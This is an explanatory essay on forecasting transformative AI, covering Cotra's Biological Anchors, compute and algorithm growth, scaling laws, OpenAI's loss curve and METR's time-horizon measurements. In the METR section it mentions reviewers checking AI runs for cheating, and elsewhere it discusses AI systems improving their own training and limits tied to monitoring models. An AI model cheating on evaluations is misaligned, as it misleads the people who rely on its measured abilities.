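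Some of the measured progress may also depend on scale. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over older designs is ten times as large in a 2025-sized model as in a 2018-sized one. Developers who build larger Transformers will then seem to have improved their algorithms tenfold without changing them. Forecasters can also count the same gain twice. If a company buys more chips, it may struggle to keep them all busy, and the share of their capacity in use might drop from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the 60%, the improvement is real, but the figures already include it as extra computing power.

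The essay tests its account on nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73. As a plausible breakdown of this 600-fold saving, the essay suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

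A forecast needs the combined effect of all these improvements, whatever their source, with each counted once. If algorithms and data together improve 1.9-fold a year instead of threefold, and training compute grows 3.6-fold, effective compute grows 6.9-fold a year. It then grows by twelve orders of magnitude in about 14 years, still much sooner than the 22 years it would take at the expected rate.

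### Growth in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (range fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. This is faster than the 3.6-fold growth in Alexander's comparison. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these two trends give 5.2-fold growth in compute a year, close to the fivefold estimate.

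The table shows how long growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes at each rate, and how much longer a target ten times as large would take.

| Growth in effective compute | Where the rate comes from | Doubling time | Twelve orders of magnitude | Extra time for a tenfold larger target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year | expected by Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander | 6.5 months | 22 years | 1.8 years |
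| 6.9-fold a year | 3.6-fold training compute, 1.9-fold algorithms and data | 4.3 months | 14 years | 1.2 years |
| 10.7-fold a year | 3.6-fold training compute, 3.0-fold algorithms | 3.5 months | 12 years | 1.0 years |
| 15-fold a year | 5-fold training compute, 3-fold algorithms | 3.1 months | 10 years | 0.9 years |

These calculations assume a constant growth rate. Training compute has grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, partly because developers have trained for longer and used a larger share of the chips. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their longest worthwhile length, about nine months, by around 2027.

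Pretraining loss also suggests that progress sped up in 2026. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later stages of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, by then at the AI evaluator METR, analysed them with two colleagues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026, it fell about seven times as fast, at a rate of 0.156 a year.

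In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) doubts that this is a lasting change. gw points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI was catching up. A single jump in effective compute brings the forecast date forward by a fixed amount, as a smaller target would, whereas a permanently higher growth rate shortens all the time that remains. A few months of data aren't enough to tell which happened.

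The loss also doesn't capture part of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and noted that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills like solving science problems and writing code.

### The critics

Most early criticism of Biological Anchors concerned its target for computing power or its assumption that hardware would keep improving. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue, because computing power that keeps growing will eventually reach any target, however absurd. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that human-level AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails.

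Recent figures support Alexander on this point. If chips had stopped getting cheaper and nothing else had changed, effective compute would have grown about tenfold a year instead of 15-fold, and twelve orders of magnitude would take 12 years instead of 10. Moore's law matters more in the later decades of Cotra's forecast, after spending reaches its limit. Nostalgebraist also complained, almost in passing, that Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress on one paper about image recognition, and this turned out to be the more important criticism.

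Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for growth rates rather than ranges that could change over time. Based on the table, someone in 2020 who allowed for any rate between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold would have forecast a date between 2032 and 2042, even with a fixed target.

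Other forecasters did not do better just by re-estimating the inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with those from a 2022 tournament for superforecasters, people with excellent records in prediction contests. Their median forecast was that better algorithms would halve the required compute every 1.6 years, which was closer to what happened than Cotra's figure. But with all their inputs, her model gave only about a 20% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2050, compared with 46% using her own. They must have been considerably more pessimistic about hardware or spending.

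Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded MIRI, rejected the method altogether because he did not believe that facts about brains or evolution could show how much computation AI would need. In the exchange paraphrased in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), he complained that people kept making such biological estimates, which always put AI about thirty years away and had never worked. Open Philanthropy's side answered that Cotra's method would also have pointed to around 2050 if someone had used it in earlier years. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, so that AI would arrive before 2050 whether or not existing methods were enough.

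Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing that most of Yudkowsky's criticism addresses assumptions about AI development that Cotra explicitly did not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on Cold Takes, he presents the method as a way to set limits on the date, because training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach and a better one could only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable use of the report, but Cotra also published probabilities, which left less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

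Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI before 2050, but says the new approach Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by early 2026. A reply on LessWrong disagreed, saying that test-time compute was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Since 2024, developers have used this technique to improve results by letting models work for longer on each question. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander had already discussed test-time compute and thought its effect too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter agreed, arguing that letting a model think for long enough soon costs more than hiring a person.

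The LessWrong author also objected to averaging the anchors. If someone multiplies five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. Cancellation doesn't help if one guess has nothing to do with the answer. The evolution anchor, for example, treats the average ancestor as having the nervous system of a nematode worm, and it is hard to see why the computation done by worms should determine how much computation AI needs. Alexander can reply that removing this anchor hardly changes the forecast, but that doesn't show that the medium-horizon anchor is right.

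Events have tested Cotra's growth rates, but nobody can check that anchor yet, because transformative AI as she defined it had not arrived by December 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, recalls putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet when the report was new and getting a median of about 2030. When a critic suggested that he had chosen numbers to fit a date he already had in mind, he replied that experimenting with the model had changed his mind about the date.

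## Does doubling the computing power double the ability?

Drum's lake analogy and Cotra's model both predict when enough computing power will exist. Readers of the lake story usually also conclude that ability grows in proportion to computing power, so that a machine with 1% of the brain's speed has about 1% of its intelligence. Drum never argues for this, and the water in the lake represents only speed. Whether AI should look hopeless until just before it succeeds depends on how ability grows as computers get faster.

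### Three ways ability could grow

Ability might double each time computing power doubles, or it might increase by the same amount each time. A skill might also be absent until computing power reaches some minimum.

The table applies each relation to the 56 doublings in Drum's story. It shows ability as a share of its level when the lake is full. The last row is based on the assumption that the skill needs a full lake.

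| How ability grows | Halfway (28 doublings, 1982) | Ten doublings left (about 2010) | One doubling left | What an observer sees halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in proportion to computing power | 0.0000004% | 0.1% | 50% | nothing |
| by a fixed step per doubling | 50% | 82% | 98% | half the final ability |
| only past a threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% | nothing |

Halfway through, nobody could tell whether ability grows in proportion to computing power or appears only at a threshold, because the lake bed looks dry in both cases. Proportional growth would end with fifteen years of visible, accelerating progress, while with a threshold there would be no sign of the skill even one doubling before it appeared. If each doubling instead adds a fixed amount of ability, an observer in 1982 would see half the final ability and could predict the right date by extending a straight line, the habit that Drum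 blames for bad forecasts.

Drum was mostly interested in ability that people would notice. In his 2017 version of the argument, he wrote that the step from a bacterium's brainpower to a nematode's is huge but has little practical effect. A bacterium has no neurons, and the nematode *C. elegans* has 302. A person has about 285 million times as many neurons as the worm, or 28 doublings, which by this count puts the worm at the halfway point of Drum's story, in 1982. But the computers of 1982 could keep a company's accounts and beat most people at chess, so a machine's share of the brain's power is a poor guide to the jobs it can do.

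Progress can also be steady overall when each skill has its own threshold. Suppose there are ten jobs, and each needs ten times as much computing power as the one before. Machines would take over each job abruptly, without warning to the workers, but the number of jobs machines could do would rise by one with about every 3.3 doublings of computing power. For Drum's forecast of sudden mass unemployment to come true, the thresholds for many kinds of work would have to lie close together.

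### Scaling laws

Researchers have measured how computing power affects one ability, predicting text. Language models learn by guessing the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and pretraining loss measures their errors. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, 50% gives 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30. The average over many tokens is the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity.

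When developers build larger models and train them on more text, this loss falls along a predictable curve. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the curve as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the training compute. For training compute *C*, one can write it as

*L* = *L*₀ × (*C*/*C*₀)^(−α)

where *L*₀ is the loss of a model trained with compute *C*₀, and α is a small positive number. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues put α at about 0.05 for models of the best size for their compute.

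With that exponent, doubling the training compute lowers the loss by 3.4% (2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.966), and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Each halving of the loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, times the compute, which is about a million. Those 20 doublings would take 30 years at Drum's pace, or almost nine at the recent growth in training compute of about fivefold a year.

As compute grows exponentially, prediction improves in modest, slightly shrinking steps. If a model starts with a loss of 2.00, successive tenfold increases in compute lower it to 1.78, 1.59, 1.42 and 1.26. Each doubling of compute therefore improves prediction by a nearly fixed amount, whereas the water in the Lake Michigan analogy doubles each time. Sam Altman made a similar point in February 2025, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

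A small fall in the average loss can still bring a useful new skill, partly because most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem is 1,000 tokens long and its last token is the answer. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 90% and predicts everything else as before, it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, but its average loss falls by only 0.0022.

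Long tasks also magnify small gains in reliability. If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets 2% of steps wrong finishes the job 13% of the time. At a 1% error rate it finishes 37% of the time, and at 0.5%, 61%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real models can notice and fix some of their mistakes. But a smooth improvement in prediction could look like a threshold to someone who only checks whether the job is finished.

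### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, his November 2026 post, which included OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki argued that AI progress comes mainly from training better predictors, and that most other techniques harness the intelligence this training produces. He proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models better.

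KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The table adds the probability corresponding to each loss, e^(−*L*), which is a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Loss | Corresponding probability | What Pachocki says came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
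| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| a newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| none yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | further major abilities, which he cannot name |

The loss fell by only a sixth between GPT-4 and the newer model. Yet once OpenAI switched to that model, Pachocki reports, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single discussion thread. The threshold relation predicts this sort of jump. However, the newer model had also learned to reason at length in ways that GPT-4 had not, so the fall in loss can't explain all of the improvement. Pachocki also matched the abilities to the losses afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About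 the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

How close 0.76 is to the lowest possible loss also matters, because some text is impossible for any model to predict. KIberblick notes that nobody knows what this minimum is. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove an eighth of the avoidable error if the minimum were zero, but half of it if the minimum were 0.60. Small improvements near the minimum could therefore represent large gains.

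OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, according to Cotra and Denain. Steady growth in compute cannot explain this acceleration, because under a scaling law the loss should then fall by slightly less each year. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, the slow period corresponds to effective compute growing about 1.6-fold a year, and the fast period to more than 40-fold. These figures are rough because the exponent may differ for OpenAI's test data. But no company's supply of chips grows 40-fold in a year, so most of the change must have come from something other than additional chips. That is consistent with gw's view that OpenAI was applying two years of delayed research all at once.

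Part of the bend may also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. The test data is OpenAI's own source code, so a model trained on a larger share of code could score better on it without predicting other text any better. Raschka mentions that companies adjust the amount of code in the training mix. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

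The same post raises the concern that the published figures may not account for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens from the same text, each token would contain more to predict, and a loss of 0.91 would become 0.96 with no change in the quality of the predictions. This would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration afterwards.

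### Better models with the same loss

Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but few people who used both would call them equally capable. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 marked a turning point in late 2025. He wrote that small improvements had carried the models across "an invisible capability line", beyond which they could suddenly solve many harder coding problems. OpenAI's improvement must have come almost entirely from later stages of training and from letting the model reason for longer.

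Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an even clearer example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127. Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Such a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which improves the answer but does not lower the model's pretraining loss. KIberblick also mentions Google DeepMind research, published in January 2026, which showed that a model with lower loss is not always better.

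Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much these other methods contribute. He studied models whose weights anyone can download and measured their ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, the score rose 52% as fast as it did for the best reasoning models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. So about half of the best models' progress did not depend on better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

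Ability and loss have sped up at different times. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of ability accelerated when reasoning models arrived, a period when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but two general indexes of ability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

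A forecaster who knows the training compute can estimate a model's loss fairly well, at least while methods stay the same, but the loss is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

### The software objection

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, replied to Drum in 2013 that hardware alone does not produce AI. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had based a 1993 forecast on hardware trends, but conceded ten years later that people might have powerful enough computers and still not know how to program them. Muehlhauser agreed, writing that computing power grew predictably but AI probably needed new mathematical insights, which come at irregular intervals.

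Muehlhauser illustrated this with a story about the mathematician David Hilbert. In the 1920s Hilbert told an audience that they would probably all live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no ordinary polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. He had the order backwards. Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental a few years later, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis was still unproven when Muehlhauser wrote.

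Muehlhauser did not think software always lagged behind hardware. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Of that 43-million-fold improvement, faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue used 1.5 trillion instructions per second to match the world champion in 1997. Six years later, Deep Junior did it with a hundredth as many. Drum's lake analogy leaves out improvements of this kind, which could bring AI sooner than the hardware trend suggests, though missing ideas could equally delay it.

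Muehlhauser therefore asked for a better measure to extrapolate. Progress on it should be predictable, and a certain level of performance on it should robustly imply human-level AI. He knew of no measure that met both conditions.

Chess programs improved regularly for decades, and people who simply extended the trend predicted almost exactly when one would beat the world champion. Most entrants in the 1989 world computer chess championship predicted less accurately, even though they built such programs. Of the 43 asked for a date, one guessed the right year, 28 named a later one and one answered "never". But a champion program did not imply human-level AI. In 1976, the statistician I. J. Good expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machines very close to superhuman intelligence, which Deep Blue did not do.

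Pretraining loss meets neither condition, though it comes closer than any measure available in 2013. Its trend held for more than three years and then changed abruptly, and nobody knows which loss corresponds to human-level ability. Researchers also measure the length of task that an AI system can complete, which has the advantage of a human unit.

Muehlhauser concluded that it was unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or 70% confident that it would take more than 100. Drum had called true AI very likely within a couple of decades, and his date of 2040 was 27 years away, so he was too confident by Muehlhauser's standard.

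### When hardware improves software

Drum accepted much of the objection. In his 2018 post for Mother Jones, he called software "almost certainly the gating item". He expected true AI in two or three decades, well after computers as powerful as a brain became affordable, and only if researchers worked out how to write the code. He thought cheaper hardware would help them, because at first only one or two hundred researchers with gigantic budgets could use such computers, and software research would "skyrocket" once tens of thousands could.

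AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012, ran on two graphics cards made for video games. Its main ideas dated from the 1980s, but earlier researchers had lacked the computing power and the labelled pictures to show how well they worked. Cheap hardware let a small university group test those ideas on a much larger scale. By contrast, large training runs for the leading language models cost so much that only a few companies can afford them. Even at those companies, the available computing power limits how many new ideas researchers can test.

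Some improvements to AI software are only worthwhile in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Dividing a network into specialised parts, only some of which process each token, might make a training run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A researcher with a small computer might reasonably abandon an idea that a company with a large one would adopt. Extra hardware can therefore make existing software better, as well as help people find new software.

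Davidson asks whether this would prevent AI systems from rapidly improving their own algorithms without new chips. He thinks it would slow them only slightly, given how often he believes companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to its own training methods soon. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as early as 2027. In that case, computing power would produce software by running the AI systems that write it.

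The objection depends on a sharp distinction between hardware and software, which progress since 2013 has weakened. General methods, applied with far more computation, achieved much of what many people had expected to require separate insights for language, vision and reasoning. But Muehlhauser was right that the timing of progress would also depend on ideas. Researchers developed the Transformer and reinforcement learning for reasoning, and no chart of computing power could have predicted when they would do so.

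### Can intelligence double?

A deeper objection is that ability is not something that can double. Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, not a single quantity like loudness. If it were one quantity, scientists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but they have no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

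Kelly also asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was doubling at regular intervals, and they agreed that they had no measure of it. The only exponential growth he could find was in the inputs. Kurzweil replied that intelligence is a hierarchy of levels and that adding each level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so levels accumulate linearly. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion. Linear progress can still reach human level early if few levels remain, however, and Kurzweil thought that machines were not many levels away from the human neocortex. He kept his forecast of human-level AI in 2029.

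Today's indexes do not provide a unit of ability. o3's score of 149 is 17% higher than GPT-4o's 127, but this does not mean o3 is 17% more intelligent, because the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the index, as it does with IQ. Similarly, a chess player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them at every level of the game, but nobody can say how many points make a player twice as good. Epoch AI accepts that no single, objective measure of long-term improvement exists, though it found dramatic gains on tests both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

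Kelly's argument is strong against the claim that ability doubles every 18 months, or at any other interval, but weaker against forecasts of what machines will be able to do. Drum's main concern was jobs, and an employer doesn't need a theory of intelligence to find out whether a machine does a job as well and as cheaply as a person. One can define human-level AI as a list of such tasks and estimate when machines will be able to do them all, even if they master some tasks before others.

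Kelly also claimed that a general system could not outperform specialised ones, because every design involves trade-offs. Language models are evidence against this. The same pretrained model can translate, write programs and prove theorems, often better than older programs built for one of those tasks. Raschka finds it fascinating that a measure as simple as next-token prediction still tracks practical performance so well. Kelly's kinds of thinking may be distinct, but many of them have improved together in these models.

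### The price of each gain

Drum's story leaves out cost. If each equal gain in ability requires doubling the computing power, the cost doubles each time too, unless computing gets cheaper at the same rate. Ord has argued that the scaling laws, which companies cite as a reason to build ever larger models, describe very poor returns, since halving the loss takes a million times the compute.

Ord has also examined the cost of running AI systems. Letting models work for longer on each question adds to the cost of each use. By his account, the hourly cost of some AI systems has risen close to that of a human worker. If this continued, AI systems could become able to do a job some time before it made economic sense to use them for it.

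How long that delay would last depends on how quickly a given level of ability gets cheaper. Suppose an AI system can do a job but costs ten times as much as a person. If the price of that ability halves every year, the system becomes competitive after 3.3 years. If the price falls by 90% a year, that takes one year. The most capable systems can keep getting more expensive while each skill gets cheaper, so anyone forecasting mass unemployment needs to estimate when the skill will be affordable.

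Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that rising running costs explain most of the recent gains. One commenter suggested checking whether those costs double faster than the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. If a system completes tasks that are twice as long and each costs twice as much to run, the cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same. By this measure, each gain is more expensive than the last only if spending per task grows faster than task length.

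## Has measured AI ability followed a doubling curve?

The length of software tasks that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and it has doubled faster since 2023. The AI evaluator METR tracks it with the time horizon, the length, in human working time, of tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was hard to tell from ordinary test scores what an AI system could do in practice. Unlike most test scores, a length of time can double, so the time horizon can be compared fairly directly with the water in Drum's lake.

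### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has a definite result that a program can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed on these tasks are professionals with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For two people, that is the square root of the product of their times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

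METR then has each AI attempt every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. The next step is to fit a curve to the AI's successes and failures. If *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log2(*t*)

where *a* is higher for a more capable AI and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50%, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes.

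An imaginary AI with a horizon of one hour and a *b* of 0.6 would succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. METR also reports the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time, which would be 12 minutes for this one.

Finally, METR plots each AI's horizon against its release date, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. If the line rises from one hour to four hours in eight months, the horizon has doubled twice and the doubling time is four months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the straight line comes from the data rather than from exponential growth built into the method.

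A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. The horizon implies about even odds on two-hour tasks overall, but not on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve one each.

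### The record

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of these estimates, plus one for Claude Opus 4.6 published the following month.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
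| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2025, METR found that the time horizons of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR revised its estimates, that long-run figure stayed the same, but the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days, or a little over four months, with an error range of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, the estimate was 89 days.

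On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), with a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

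These doubling times lead to very different forecasts, even over one year. Each row of the next table starts from a horizon of five hours, roughly that of Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | March 2025, models since 2019 | 3.3-fold | 16 hours |
| 131 days | January 2026, models since 2023 | 6.9-fold | 35 hours |
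| 3.6 months | November 2026 | 10-fold | 50 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, which is between the two faster forecasts and far above the slowest.

A quantity whose doubling time shrinks is growing faster than exponentially. The horizon's growth may have sped up gradually, or it may have switched from one exponential rate to another around 2023 or 2024. The post *METR Time Horizons*, a response to the January revision, estimated the new pace at tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Growth had not slowed by November 2026. Other trajectories are also possible, since *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the measurements equally well, and each gives a different forecast.

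Part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. Horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks, compared with every 131 days on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper although neither model had changed. But growth also sped up on the old tasks, where horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024.

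### How far to trust the numbers

The January set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates. No task was longer than 30 hours. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks often makes the time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. If an AI sometimes fails at very easy tasks, the curve flattens and its 50% point moves to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves would lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

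The measurement also becomes less reliable as AI improves. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. This left few tasks hard enough to find the limit of its ability, and the upper end of the error range for its time horizon was more than five times the estimate. In May 2026 METR added a warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. The November tasks extend the range, but most of their lengths are again estimates.

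Even the tasks that people did complete have uncertain lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates how much this uncertainty affects the horizons. METR averages only the successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after five, the task counts as two hours long, though a typical expert evidently needs more. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the recorded lengths are all too high, or all too low, by as much as one expert typically differs from another, the horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3.

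The doubling time moved by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, because multiplying every length by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it moves the date of any milestone by about four months. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger experts may have attempted the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR. If so, the long tasks are longer than recorded and the horizon has been growing faster than METR's line shows.

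In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned a different assumption behind METR's curve, that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for the AI. They let the increase vary with task length and fitted their model to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range but barely changed between two and thirty minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. To test the model, they fitted it to four-fifths of the groups of related tasks and predicted the results on the rest. It did better than the version with equal increases on all twelve measures they tried.

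By METR's figures, AI progressed faster on the harder part, which doesn't fit the idea that it only seemed to speed up because it was crossing the easy stretch. The horizon took 23 months to go from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Sonnet 3.7's one hour, mostly within the easy stretch. That is about four doublings, at more than five months each. It then took nine months to reach the 5.3 hours of Opus 4.5, at less than four months per doubling.

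Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they find that the vertical axis of METR's chart may measure something other than minutes. They estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into a length of time, and after rescaling, their chart was almost identical to METR's. On their chart, ability rises by about the same amount each year. The same record shows exponential growth in hours and roughly linear growth in ability, and the linear growth resembles the fixed step per doubling found in scaling laws.

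Neither reading has a better claim to be true, because AI ability has no agreed unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts this with temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. However one interprets ability, the time horizon has doubled repeatedly, and an employer can use it to judge roughly how large a software task to give an AI.

### Longer tasks

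Drum's lake analogy can also be applied to the time horizon, with a full lake representing a working month of 160 hours. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was 3.5 minutes, less than 0.04% of that month, so the lake would still have looked dry. Opus 4.5 reached 3% in November 2025. A working week is 25%, and at the latest rate, the two doublings from a week to a month would take about seven months.

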